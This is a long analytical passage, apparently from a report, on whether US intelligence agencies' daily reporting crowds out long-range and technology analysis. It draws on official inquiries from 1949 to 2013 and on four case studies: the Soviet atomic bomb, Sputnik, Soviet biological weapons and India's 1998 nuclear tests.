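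John Heidenrich makes the opposing case in *The State of Strategic Intelligence* (2007), published in the CIA's journal. He argues that analysts were too isolated from policymakers during the Cold War, but that a reform in the early 1990s brought them too close, so customers' daily wishes now set the agenda. In his view, customers never asked for that responsibility and trust the agencies to know what they will need later, much as a patient expects a doctor to suggest a test.

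He also thought there was more demand than managers assumed. The military was paying for broad studies of foreign countries' politics, economies and cultures, but private companies produced most of them. These studies supported military operations, so they are better evidence of demand for in-depth analysis than for long-range analysis.

The three complaints that Heidenrich quotes from "a survey of hundreds" of analysts all come from Johnston's book, so his article is not a second source on analysts' lack of time. One of the complaints is about the fall from 60% to between 20% and 25%, and those figures come from one person in the book.

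Heidenrich also reports that about half of US analysts had been in the job for less than five years. General Michael Hayden told Congress in 2006 that for every ten CIA analysts with less than four years' experience, only one had more than ten years'. Carl Ford, a former head of intelligence at the State Department, said that most analysts no longer knew how to do strategic work. Such a workforce would struggle to write good long-range studies even if managers asked for and rewarded them, a problem March's theory also predicts.

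### The pull of the President's Daily Brief

President George W. Bush spent up to an hour each morning on the President's Daily Brief. According to Lieberthal, getting an item into the brief became a major goal for analysts, and the CIA rewarded those whose items Bush found interesting or useful. Lieberthal says this drew analysts away from deeper research. The brief had room only for short items, and analysts sometimes exaggerated to get one accepted. They also sometimes withheld useful information so it would appear in the brief first.

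A president's interests also affected the choice of subjects. Lieberthal says that analysts gave little attention to climate change under Bush because the president preferred other subjects. Here a customer's preferences drew attention away from a problem that develops over decades, although one example is not enough to establish how often this happened.

Bush also made time for longer discussions. Fingar, who oversaw analysis for all the agencies at the time, estimated that analysts had given Bush almost 100 "deep dives" by September 2008. In each one, they briefed him in person on a single issue. A president can evidently create demand for in-depth analysis, but Lieberthal's examples of deep-dive subjects are Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was already at war.

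Lieberthal thought the brief was less dominant in the first months of the Obama administration, though most of the problems remained to some extent. A change of president is a nearly ideal test of tasking, because the main customer changes while most of the analysts stay. But Lieberthal did not compare what the analysts wrote before and after the change.

Two notices that National Security Agency managers wrote for their own staff show the same pull. In *Wanted*, a manager urges analysts to write for the brief and concedes that this takes time from their daily reports on intercepted communications: "I'm willing to accept that tradeoff." The other notice describes managers who were still trying to get analysts to accept the tradeoff. The brief took time from other current work, so the notices are not evidence that it displaced long-range studies. The analysts' reluctance also suggests that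 not every analyst chases the most prestigious product.

Even staff whose job was to look further ahead felt pressure to work on current reporting. Heidenrich reports that Robert Hutchings, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, worried that its staff had become too involved in preparing the president's morning briefings. Simon had predicted that good planning units would be drawn into current work in this way.

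### Analysts who study technology

Readers can trace very little of this testimony to technology analysts. Johnston sorted the intelligence professionals in his study into three groups by agency. The largest, with 214 people, combined the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau with the agencies that run satellites and intercept communications. To protect people's identities, he then removed the labels that linked quotations to types of job. Readers therefore can't tell whether the analyst who remembered having 60% of the week for long-term work studied technology.

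Lieberthal describes a different obstacle. In the Defense Department's agencies, separate units studied separate parts of a new foreign missile, and typically no unit looked at the whole system. Specialists in engines or other components were excellent at their subjects, but the agencies rarely combined their work with research on the country's politics and economy, even though a country's investments can reveal what it intends to build.

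A long-range assessment of a technology needs that combination. These units had plenty of money and expertise, so relieving them of daily items would not have solved the problem. Someone would have had to assign a team to the whole system, and Lieberthal recommended more assignments led jointly by people from different disciplines.

He also thought that the mistaken 2002 judgment about Iraq's weapons had made analysts too cautious, so they cited every relevant source but left readers to draw the conclusions. This caution probably harms long-range work the most, because no secret document can establish what a laboratory will achieve in ten years. Some of the weakness in long-range analysis therefore has little to do with tasking.

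### Wartime interviews and missing counts

Johnston began work four days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and his two-year fellowship covered the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Agencies should do more current reporting in such a period, even with good incentives. He had no earlier study for comparison. The analyst who looked back 15 years was comparing wartime with the last years of the Cold War, so the drop in long-term work could have been partly temporary. Johnston was unsure whether anger about the attacks had made people less reliable or more honest.

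Johnston and Nolan both took written notes because security rules prohibited recordings. Nolan sometimes asked people to wait or repeat themselves so that she could write down their exact words. Quotations in both studies may still differ slightly from what people said. Johnston warned that his methods could not measure how much any one cause mattered, and that his findings might not apply to all analysts.

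Neither researcher counted reports by how far ahead they looked, though the agencies could have. Lieberthal describes a central library that held 750,000 intelligence products by September 2008 and was adding 20,000 a week. It was meant partly for checking what the agencies produced against national priorities. Someone with the right clearance could sort random samples from different years by time horizon.

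The count would need to include hours of work as well as reports. In the earlier made-up example, a daily item took 5 hours and a technology study took 400. An agency that divided its time equally between them would produce 80 daily items for every study, so studies would make up just over 1% of its reports. Anyone who counted only reports would think the agency had almost given up on long-range work.

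## What official inquiries have found since 1949

Immerman (2011) counts about twenty commissions, committees and panels that proposed changes to American intelligence in the CIA's first 65 years. Several said that daily reporting crowds out research, but they blamed different causes. Although official investigators have the clearances to measure how agencies divide their time, the evidence they published is mostly testimony.

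### Too little guidance in 1949

In early 1948, when the CIA was a few months old, the National Security Council asked three veterans of wartime intelligence to examine it. Drawing on conversations with about 300 people, Dulles, Jackson and Correa (1949) concluded in *The Central Intelligence Agency and National Organization for Intelligence* that the CIA was neglecting two of its main jobs, coordinating the other agencies and combining everyone's best judgment into national estimates.

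The office responsible for estimates spent much of its effort on other products. One was a Daily Summary for the president and senior officials, which excerpted a few cables from the previous 24 hours. About 90% of it came from the State Department, which also sent out its own summaries. The three men wanted the CIA to stop publishing it in that form, partly because fragments without background could mislead readers.

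This only partly matches the modern complaint, because daily reporting was not the whole problem. The same office also wrote studies that few people needed, including one on tungsten in South Korea. Its staff had little guidance on what to report, so they largely chose their own subjects and priorities. Much of the trouble therefore came from too little tasking, and some of the work that displaced national estimates was research.

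The three men wanted estimates that officials would accept as authoritative, but did not ask for work that looked further ahead. The example they praised was a March 1948 judgment on the likelihood of war within 60 days. When the agencies tried to extend that estimate in April, the Air Force dissented because it thought speculating beyond the short term was unwise.

Little changed until June 1950, when the CIA failed to foresee North Korea's invasion of the South. According to *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (Warner and McDonald, 2005), a new director, Walter Bedell Smith, then hired both Jackson and Dulles and split the office into three parts, for national estimates, research and current intelligence. The current intelligence office wrote a daily bulletin for the president. The survey had recommended ending the daily product in its existing form, but the reform gave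 it its own staff.

Smith's split resembles the division of work that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. Comparing research from before and after the split would be a useful test of their recommendation, but no one has done this. The results would also be hard to interpret, because the Korean War changed much else at the same time. According to the CIA (1994), covert operations in East Asia soon took up an enormous share of the agency's resources.

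### The "current events" syndrome

The Senate Select Committee led by Frank Church, usually known as the Church Committee, gave the fullest official version of the complaint in its 1976 report. The report is mostly about secret operations and their abuses, but one chapter deals with analysis.

The committee first pointed to demand from policymakers, who wanted current information on more and more topics. The CIA's analysts therefore had to spend much of their effort following events day by day, and had fewer resources for problems of long-range importance and less interest in them. Policymakers also received large amounts of raw reporting directly, and analysts felt they had to compete with it on speed.

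The committee thought this changed how analysts reasoned as well as what they worked on. Analysts concentrated on the latest report without weighing it against everything they already knew, a habit the committee called "incremental analysis". Some observers believed the habit made it harder both to warn of crises and to recognize long-term trends.

As an example of a missed trend, the committee cited the CIA inspector general's 1966 Cunningham Report. In the early 1960s the agency's China specialists had so many broadcasts and daily reports to read that they gave too little thought to the growing split between China and the Soviet Union. This is probably the best example in any of the inquiries, because it identifies the analysts, the work that occupied them and the question they neglected. But the inspector general was writing after the split had become obvious. The CIA also still had Smith's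 separate offices in the early 1960s. Separation therefore had not solved the problem, unless these specialists belonged to the current intelligence office and were doing their job.

For crisis warning, the committee relied on internal post-mortems of the 1973 Middle East war and the 1974 Cyprus crisis. Analysts had failed to give short-term warning of either. These cases suggest that hurried current reporting can be poor even at warning of crises, but they are weak evidence that ten-year studies were needed. The post-mortems also blamed a shortage of talented staff and analysts' belief that rational leaders would not start such conflicts, neither of which has much to do with tasking.

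The CIA had already tried a partial remedy in 1974, when it created an Office of Political Research. The office had about 40 to 50 analysts, and its managers tried to keep them away from routine requests. The only other part of the agency with a regular arrangement for senior people to do only analysis had been the Office of National Estimates, which the agency lost in 1973. Elsewhere, the best analysts had to become supervisors to reach the top grades. That requirement is a different career problem from the one Johnston's interviewees described, because it would take good analysts away from research even if nobody rewarded daily items.

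The CIA's analytic directorate agreed that it should do more long-term work, and named food supplies, raw materials, population and pollution as subjects that would "clearly" concern national security officials within ten years. By 1986 those officials were still far more concerned with Soviet military power than with pollution, so the forecast was at best early. If the directorate had moved many analysts to these subjects in 1976, it might have waited a long time for officials to want the results.

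### Different questions after the Cold War

In 1994 Congress created the Commission on the Roles and Capabilities of the United States Intelligence Community, known as the Aspin-Brown Commission after its two successive chairmen. Budgets were falling, a spy for the Soviet Union and later Russia had been working inside the CIA, and members of Congress were angry about the cost of the satellite agency's new headquarters. No single failure of warning prompted the inquiry. According to Warner and McDonald, the commission concluded in 1996 that neither collection nor analysis was broken. Its concern about the future was mostly financial, because staff costs were crowding out investment in new technology for the agencies' own use.

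The staff of the House Intelligence Committee studied the same agencies that year and were more critical. They described collection priorities "favoring near-term crises at the expense of baseline capabilities and future needs". This is close to the claim about tasking, although it concerns collectors rather than analysts. The staff were deciding what the agencies should look like in 10 to 15 years, so they were more likely to notice what the agencies lacked for the future.

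Congress took ideas from both studies. It added a deputy director to manage the agencies as a group, created three assistant directors, and merged the offices that interpreted satellite images. None of these changes reserved analysts' time for research.

The 9/11 Commission had far more influence. Its July 2004 report led within months to a law creating the Director of National Intelligence, who later took charge of the priorities framework. Warner and McDonald present the law mainly as a change in who runs the agencies. The September 11 plot was an immediate threat, not a slow development, so the failure to stop it is a poor test of whether agencies neglect the long term.

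### Iraq and the reward for short items

President George W. Bush created another commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, after it became clear that Iraq did not have the weapons US agencies had described. Colby and Baker (2014) write that he acted under political pressure and hoped to head off a congressional panel. The *Analysis* chapter of the WMD Commission's report (2005) contains the most direct official statement that rewards favour short-term work.

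The commission found that agencies often rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they produced rather than for depth or quality. One analyst said an office with nothing in the President's Daily Brief had a bare cupboard. Another, who worked on Iraq, had given up long-term research and then stopped reading the daily intelligence reports. A junior colleague with no expertise in Iraqi weapons picked out the ones that looked interesting.

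A senior intelligence officer said that an item in the brief could prompt a policymaker to ask a question, and the answer would become another item, so the subject took up more space. The brief's staff also favoured topics that had interested the president the last time they came up. In this way, direct requests can determine what analysts write without anyone deciding that the subject deserves so much attention.

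The commission's published evidence for these rewards is similar to Johnston's. Its notes attribute the two examples to interviews with current and former CIA analysts, and the commission called the Iraq example unusually dramatic. It included its statistics on the problem only in the classified version of its report. The interviews took place a year or two after Johnston's fellowship, so the two studies partly describe the same wartime agency.

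Staff losses also contributed to the shortage of research. The number of analysts had fallen by more than a third between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, and many of the best had left. Suppose an office of 30 analysts needs 15 of them for daily items. If it shrinks to 20 and the daily work stays the same, only five are left for everything else, so a one-third cut in staff becomes a two-thirds cut in other work. Tasking still matters in this example, because managers chose to protect the daily items, but a bigger budget might have helped as much as a better promotion system.

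The WMD Commission, led by Silberman and Robb, proposed a long-term research unit under the National Intelligence Council. At least half its analysts would be on loan from other offices, typically for two years. This addressed Simon's worry that planners either get drawn into urgent work or lose touch with everyone else. In its letter to the president, the commission added that the new intelligence director should not attend every daily briefing, because the agencies' long-term needs would suffer if the director did.

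The commission was much more cautious about the brief itself. It wanted the brief restructured but said that only the president could decide how often he wanted intelligence and in what form. According to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*, Silberman said the commission had no authority to consider how policymakers had used the intelligence they received. It could therefore describe the pressure on analysts but could not test whether policymakers had good reasons for their requests.

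### Technology

The inquiries seem to contradict one another on technology. In 1949 Dulles, Jackson and Correa found scientific intelligence scattered among agencies, with no recognised way to produce an authoritative estimate. In 1976 the Church Committee credited analysts with a "very good record" in technical assessment. In 2005 the WMD Commission quoted an official who called the agencies' work on science and weapons "mediocre at best".

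These judgments concern different kinds of work, and an agency can be very good at counting missiles but poor at predicting what laboratories will produce in ten years. The Church Committee praised analysts' knowledge of existing hardware, such as the size and make-up of Soviet missile forces, for which technical collection supplied hard data. It thought they were worse at forecasting trends. The WMD Commission was more worried about emerging technologies, including biological weapons, cyber warfare and Chinese "technology leapfrogging".

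The WMD Commission also found that editors generally considered technical assessments too cumbersome for the President's Daily Brief, and that briefers without technical training found them hard to discuss. The commission thought analysts would probably conclude that such work mattered less. This would discourage a technical report about last week as much as one about the next decade, so the bias is against difficult material and only indirectly against long-term work.

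Staffing problems made things worse. Managers told the commission that they had trouble keeping technical analysts, who had expected to work on their specialities but were pulled into other subjects. The commission wanted one official to lead improvements in science and weapons analysis across all the agencies, and it wanted money set aside for in-depth research on emerging technologies.

Eight years later, the *Report of the National Commission* (2013) reviewed, at Congress's request, the research that intelligence agencies fund to improve their own tools. The commission also concluded that the agencies made only a "limited effort" to understand adversaries' research plans, especially outside the military. One of the 15 managers who oversaw intelligence by subject was responsible for science and technology, but that office gave too little attention to private companies around the world,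 where many of the advances were happening.

The commission also wrote that, in research on their own equipment and methods, the agencies had spent a decade on "immediate military necessities" and small improvements for specific purposes. This finding shows the same preference for urgent work in a related activity, but it does not show that crises displaced long-horizon assessments of foreign technology.

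The commission's recommendations are better evidence about tasking. The commission told the Director's office to identify priorities for scientific and technical intelligence and to write requirements into the strategies that guide collection and analysis. That implies the existing strategies did not cover the subject well enough. But a lack of interest or expertise, rather than a focus on current crises, could explain that gap. The commission put much of the blame on how fast research was spreading around the world.

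It found budgets hard to examine because agencies had difficulty accounting for their research spending, some of which was included in the budgets of other activities. It also said that citizenship rules, security clearances and competition from private employers made scientists hard to recruit. More demand for technology assessments would not by itself produce people who could write them.

The commission set targets that Congress could check. It expected three things within a year: a new group for scientific and technical intelligence, a set of written requirements, and a process for using the results. It also asked for follow-up hearings. The targets covered only organization and procedure, so an agency could meet them all and still produce assessments that were wrong or that nobody used. Rewarding completed studies has the same problem.

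### Hindsight and borrowed evidence

The 9/11 and WMD commissions were set up after intelligence failures, and the Church Committee drew on post-mortems of failures. An investigator who starts from a failure can easily mistake a common working condition for the cause of that failure.

| | Desks busy with daily items | Other desks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of desks | 80 | 20 |
| Serious mistakes | 8 | 2 |
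| Mistakes per desk | 10% | 10% |

To find out whether daily work causes failures, an inquiry has to examine desks that did well too. If it investigates only the failures, it will find that eight out of ten happened at busy desks, where analysts will say truthfully that they had no time to think. Yet daily work looks harmless once the other desks are included.

The WMD Commission did part of this. It studied Libya and Afghanistan as well as Iraq, and PBS's *Inaccurate Intelligence* describes the commission as having examined both successes and failures. But the commission's public chapter on analysis does not compare how much daily work the different teams had.

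Investigators also know in hindsight which subject the analysts should have studied. In the early 1960s, a China specialist with six free months could have written about the split with Moscow, or about one of many trends that came to nothing. The inspector general already knew that the split had mattered. A fair test would be based on what analysts chose to study when they had the time, and how often they chose well.

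The inquiries are also not independent of one another. The Church Committee took its China example from the Cunningham Report. In 1948 a task force under Ferdinand Eberstadt warned that misjudging enemy science could be more catastrophic than any other intelligence failure. The National Commission quoted that warning at the front of its 2013 report, followed by its own updated version.

The inquiries also differ in their complaints. The WMD Commission wrote that it had "trod a well-worn path" and listed many predecessors, including the Church Committee, the 9/11 Commission and an inquiry into India's 1998 nuclear tests. It cited those three as sources on poor coordination and a reluctance to share information, but cited only the House and Senate intelligence committees on the difficulty of doing long-term analysis under daily pressure. Official inquiries agree much more widely on how the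 agencies should work together than on how analysts should divide their time.

### An incentive or a choice

Of 14 major studies that Warner and McDonald examined, only four had substantial success in promoting the changes they proposed: the Dulles survey, the Church Committee, the 9/11 Commission and a 1971 review by James Schlesinger, which led to stronger central management. The Church Committee's main legacy was permanent congressional oversight of the agencies, rather than a cure for the "current events" syndrome. Warner and McDonald judged whether reforms happened, not whether intelligence improved, and they counted the 9/11 Commission as a success less than a year after its report.

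They also noticed that the most influential studies tended to give more power to the head of intelligence or the defense secretary. Studies also had more influence during war or when they had a powerful sponsor. A proposal to protect analysts' research time has few of these advantages. It gives no senior official a larger budget or more authority, and its benefits may arrive after the sponsor has left office. This could explain why the complaint persisted through so many reorganisations, even if most people who heard it agreed.

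The WMD Commission's 74 recommendations were better received at first. RFE/RL reported that Bush said he accepted the commission's conclusions when he released its report. But he could accept a new research unit without giving up anything in his daily brief. If customers can have both the research and the brief, their approval is weak evidence of which they value more.

Presidents have kept asking for daily intelligence through all of these inquiries, which suggests that the emphasis on current reporting is partly their choice as well as a bad habit inside the agencies. The Church Committee blamed growing demand from policymakers, and the WMD Commission left the form of the brief to the president. The Daily Summary that the 1949 survey criticised also began with a presidential request. According to Warner and McDonald, President Truman gave the CIA's predecessor the job of summarising each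 day's reports for him in 1946. But customer demand does not explain everything the agencies produced, since the same survey found that analysts chose many of their other subjects themselves.

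## Four technologies and what intelligence foresaw

The inquiries relied mostly on what people inside the agencies said about their work. Declassified forecasts provide another kind of evidence, because anyone can now compare them with what happened. Four foreign developments that surprised Americans are the first Soviet atomic bomb (1949), the Sputnik satellite (1957), the Soviet biological weapons programme that a defector exposed in 1989, and India's nuclear tests of 1998.

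Tasking could explain why analysts failed to foresee a development if they had little time for the subject and more time would have changed their forecast. It is a much weaker explanation when analysts foresaw the development but officials chose to do something else.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, CIA analysts had repeated their view that mid-1953 was the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how the forecast developed.

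| Date | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |

The forecast became less accurate over three years of work, since the range given in 1946 began only four months after the actual test. The analysts had some reason to relax. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum, reported that the previous summer the Soviet leadership had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress.

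The CIA had assigned capable people to the subject. Its Nuclear Energy Group was part of the Office of Reports and Estimates, which Walter Bedell Smith later split up. Many of the group's analysts were physicists and engineers from the wartime American bomb project. They had hoped to track Soviet work through published papers, but Soviet security made that impossible, so they looked at uranium supplies instead. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the analysts concluded that this shortage would hold the programme back.

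They also had evidence that pointed the other way. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium metal. Shipping papers later showed some of the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts concluded that the Soviets seemed to be building two plutonium reactors but lacked enough uranium to run them. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

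Steury also thinks the office may have paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb. None of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the bomb, and from 1948 it was preoccupied with Berlin and a possible communist election victory in Italy. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, describes nuclear work as a marginal part of the office's effort. This is the best evidence in the case for the tasking explanation, but the count of estimates exaggerates the neglect because CIA staff also wrote separate status reports on the Soviet project.

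More attention might not have helped. British intelligence also based its forecast mainly on the uranium shortage and expected a bomb by January 1951, which was closer but still more than a year late. Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, blamed the reliance on prewar geology. Analysts writing a full estimate might have had to reconcile the calcium with the uranium figures, or they might have repeated the same figures at greater length. Steury concludes that the analysts failed to put all the pieces together, which is a failure of reasoning more than of tasking.

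### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Nearly seven months earlier, the US agencies had completed a National Intelligence Estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957). They judged that the Soviet Union "has the capability of orbiting, in 1957, a satellite vehicle" and would probably make a major effort to be first into orbit.

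US intelligence had plenty of people working on Soviet satellites. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) describes how the CIA set up several missile units in 1955 and made its Office of Scientific Intelligence the focal point for Soviet satellites in January 1956. American U-2 aircraft photographed a new launch site. Satellites benefited from the priority officials already gave to Soviet missiles, because a rocket that can carry a warhead between continents can also put a satellite into orbit. Sputnik therefore shows that a public surprise does not prove neglect, and it is consistent with the idea that a high priority produces better foresight.

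Reporting on the Soviet satellite program also gives some support to the idea that current and long-range work can help each other. From April 1955 the CIA covered Soviet satellite plans in its weekly current summary, while its longer estimates gave dates. The first estimate, in December 1955, was that a simple satellite was possible by 1958. A month later the Office of Scientific Intelligence thought late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if the Soviets spared no expense.

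The correct date was partly luck. The CIA's *Soviet Guided Missile Capabilities and Probable Programs* (1955) had relied partly on extrapolation from American missiles, much as the bomb analysts had relied on the American timetable. Nine days after the March 1957 estimate, an internal review, the *Post-Mortem on NIE 11-5-57* (1957), listed large gaps in the evidence. The agencies had estimated that nine Soviet missile systems could already be operational, but they had firm evidence of deployment for only one. The March estimate also gave dates for more than a dozen missile systems, but people remember the satellite prediction because it came true so publicly.

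The forecast also covered only what the Soviets were capable of doing. In July 1957 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the Defense Department that the evidence was too thin to say when a launch was likely. In a 1958 review, the CIA expressed pride in its estimate but conceded that it had never predicted a launch.

One CIA officer, Eloise Page, remembered it differently. In an interview years later, she said her unit knew by May 1957 that the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. She said a colonel who headed a committee on scientific intelligence refused to circulate a memo about it because he didn't believe Soviet statements, and that she bet him a case of champagne and won. The earliest report Ryan and Keeley could find with a similar launch date is from July. If Page was right, some of the warning was lost inside the intelligence agencies before it could reach any customer.

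President Eisenhower was not surprised. In 1955 his administration had chosen Vanguard, a satellite project separate from the military missile programmes, although the Army had proposed a satellite that could have been ready a year sooner. He wanted to protect military secrets, avoid delaying missiles, and establish that satellites could legally pass over other countries. CIA officials had warned him and his advisers since 1954 that whoever launched first would gain prestige, and a policy paper he approved in May 1955 made the same point. He understood the warning but thought being second would not matter much.

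The public was shocked because almost nobody outside the government had seen the forecasts. The CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress, so other members accused it of not paying attention. Eisenhower could have revealed the U-2 photographs, which had reassured him about Soviet missiles, but he kept them secret. Most of the officials who were surprised had not been briefed.

Learning the precise launch date in mid-July would probably not have let the United States launch first, because Sputnik was then less than three months away. The first American satellite went up on 31 January 1958, about four months after Sputnik. But the warning would have given Eisenhower time to prepare the public. Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, call the episode an intelligence success. The agency had an interest in that verdict, but the text of the March estimate supports most of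 it.

After the launch, officials and members of Congress asked for many more briefings on Soviet science, and analysts were pleased that people at last wanted their work. But the intelligence system is supposed to warn of surprises, and this demand came only after one had happened.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, in April 1972. Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, was deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the research for the Soviet biological warfare programme. In *Biohazard*, he writes that the Soviet Union spent the twenty years after signing building the largest such programme in the world, and that it stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

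The first major defector was Vladimir Pasechnik. He directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes until October 1989, according to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013). His evidence was a shock, but American analysts had suspected a secret programme for years.

In April 1979 people began dying of an unusual disease in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The US Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* concluded that it was probably anthrax of the lungs and that an accident at a military facility had caused it. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to check the evidence. According to the National Security Archive, he was sceptical, partly because most of the information came second-hand from Soviet doctors. Years later, he investigated in the city and concluded that the anthrax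 had come from the military site.

By 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* had publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention by keeping an offensive programme. In the same sentence, it also accused Moscow of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, a claim that many scientists doubted. Readers who distrusted the toxin claim had a reason to distrust the claim about the offensive programme as well, though it was correct.

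*Planning a Plague*, a popular account, describes no diplomatic follow-up after the agency named an island in the Aral Sea as a test site that year. It also reports that Pasechnik confirmed the worst fears of British and American intelligence, and added to them. So the analysts had foreseen the programme's existence but not its full extent.

Lack of access is the most convincing explanation for what intelligence agencies missed. Biological weapons research can look like ordinary medicine or agriculture from outside, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the most senior decisions. An agency could have doubled its analysts without learning much more until an insider was willing to talk. Tasking may still have mattered, because collectors have to decide how hard to look for such a person. But these documents don't give the subject's priority or the number of people working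 on it, so they cannot show whether the effort was too small.

### India's nuclear tests

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and no US agency had warned that it was about to. India had first tested a device in May 1974, and the CIA had been studying its nuclear programme since at least 1958, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006). In 1998 the agencies missed India's decision to test and the timing of the tests, rather than a new technology.

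The earlier test is better evidence about tasking. In a post-mortem later published by the National Security Archive (2011), officials found that policymakers had given the Indian programme a fairly low priority, that there was "no sense of urgency" about finding out whether a test was coming, and that reporting had fallen off in the 20 months before the test. State Department analysts had warned in January 1972 that India could probably hide its preparations because collection had only a modest priority. Meanwhile, President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger were occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union, and a policy study on how to discourage an Indian test sat unused at Kissinger's desk.

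The post-mortem also blamed poor communication and an August 1972 estimate that put the chance of a decision to test at about even. It judged that the evidence in that estimate justified odds of 60 to 40. The difference is small, and the higher figure would still not have indicated when to expect the explosion.

Officials then recommended a higher priority for nuclear proliferation. In late 1995 US satellites spotted preparations at Pokhran, India's desert test site. The American ambassador showed a satellite photograph to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary, President Clinton telephoned the prime minister, and India did not test. Comparing this with the earlier Indian case doesn't isolate the effect of the changed priority, because satellites had also improved enormously in the more than twenty years between them. Burr (2013) also points out that the prime minister may not have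 intended to test.

The CIA's director asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to lead a review of the 1998 failure. His report is still secret, but the Federation of American Scientists keeps a transcript of his news conference on 2 June 1998. He described separate problems with priorities, Indian concealment and American assumptions.

Priorities clearly played some part. Jeremiah wanted important issues in countries such as India to compete more evenly for collection with "rogue states", which the agencies watched across the board. He also said that the agencies sometimes gave military commanders with troops in the field more coverage than they needed, which is close to the complaint about current crises. Asked about a report that only one person had been on duty at the time of the test, he said that one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. He added that the agencies collected far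 more images than people could examine. According to Burr, satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time.

India also hid its work well. Clark (2021) describes crews who worked at night, put heavy equipment back in its usual place by dawn, and covered cables with sand and plants. Scientists travelled under false names, and people at the site used code words in case the Americans were listening. The photograph the ambassador showed in 1995 had probably taught India something about what satellites could see. Indian officials also told American visitors that they were still reviewing security policy and would do nothing hasty. When a reporter asked how much of the surprise was due to American failure and how much to Indian success, Jeremiah answered "about equal".

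But his "bottom line" was about assumptions. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that took power in March 1998, had promised in its election manifesto to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal. American analysts and policymakers assumed that a party in office would not keep a promise with such damaging consequences. In a paper dated 13 April, four weeks before the tests, CIA analysts hardly mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that policy was not about to change. The party's leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had asked the American ambassador in 1996 what would happen if India started underground tests.

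People who didn't have to write daily intelligence items made the same mistake. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) quotes an academic specialist who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that spring that the new government was unlikely to go openly nuclear. Jeremiah said that several other governments had not expected the tests either. This suggests that more free time alone would not have corrected the assumption. But the causes probably reinforced one another. Analysts who think a test is unlikely have little reason to demand more satellite coverage, and without that coverage they see nothing to change their minds.

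A team of ten analysts and three assistants later spent about five days reviewing the evidence and pieced together signs of a coming test. But they already knew the test had happened, and similar activity had been going on at Pokhran for years. Pakistan had also warned of an Indian test, but Jeremiah joked that it had been doing so since about 1974. He did not think a correct warning in 1998 would have stopped India.

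### The causes compared

| Case | Low priority | Lack of access | Wrong assumptions | Warnings not heeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Possible: no dedicated estimate | Yes | Main cause: uranium shortage | Analysts discounted the calcium reports |
| Sputnik, 1957 | No | Partly: no firm launch date | No, on capability | Main cause: Eisenhower thought being first mattered little |
| Soviet biological weapons, before 1989 | Unknown | Main cause | Unclear | Partly: public accusation in 1986 |
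| India, 1998 | Contributed | Contributed: concealment | Probably the main cause | No: the agencies gave no warning |

Low priority is not clearly the main cause in any of the four cases. The strongest example of low priority as a cause is India's 1974 nuclear test, which is not in the table, but the post-mortem also named other problems.

The cases also differ in how far ahead analysts needed to look. The Soviet bomb is the only case in which a forecast several years ahead was plainly wrong. India in 1998 is poor evidence that agencies neglect the long term, because their long-range knowledge was good and their short-term warning failed. An analyst who spent that April checking new satellite images would have been more useful than one writing a ten-year study.

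Four cases cannot show how often tasking causes surprise. People remember them because they were shocking, so a technology that analysts foresaw and officials dealt with quietly would not be among them. All four involve governments that were hiding military work or could draw on military secrets. A technology that private companies develop partly in public might surprise intelligence agencies for different reasons, such as having too few people who understand it.

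These cases also don't show how many technologies the agencies watched to no purpose. Suppose analysts write a 400-hour study of each of 100 foreign technologies, which takes 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working for a year. If 20 of the technologies turn out to matter, the analysts have spent 2,000 hours for each useful study. If only four do, they have spent 10,000. The famous surprises show that some technologies mattered, but not whether 100 or 1,000 others looked just as threatening at the time. A study that correctly identifies an important technology may also change nothing, as happened with the estimate of March 1957.

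## What happened to government foresight offices

Governments have often tried to protect long-range work by giving it to a foresight office, a unit whose main job is to look years ahead. Simon warned that urgent work might take up such a unit's time, or that nobody would use its plans. The histories of five units in the United States, Britain and Singapore suggest that a unit is also at risk when powerful people read its work and dislike it.

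| Office | Who set its questions | Main readers | Size | Legal footing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Futures Group (US), which wrote Global Trends | Mostly its own staff | New administrations and the public | Small team | None of its own, though a law establishes its parent council | Closed in 2025 |
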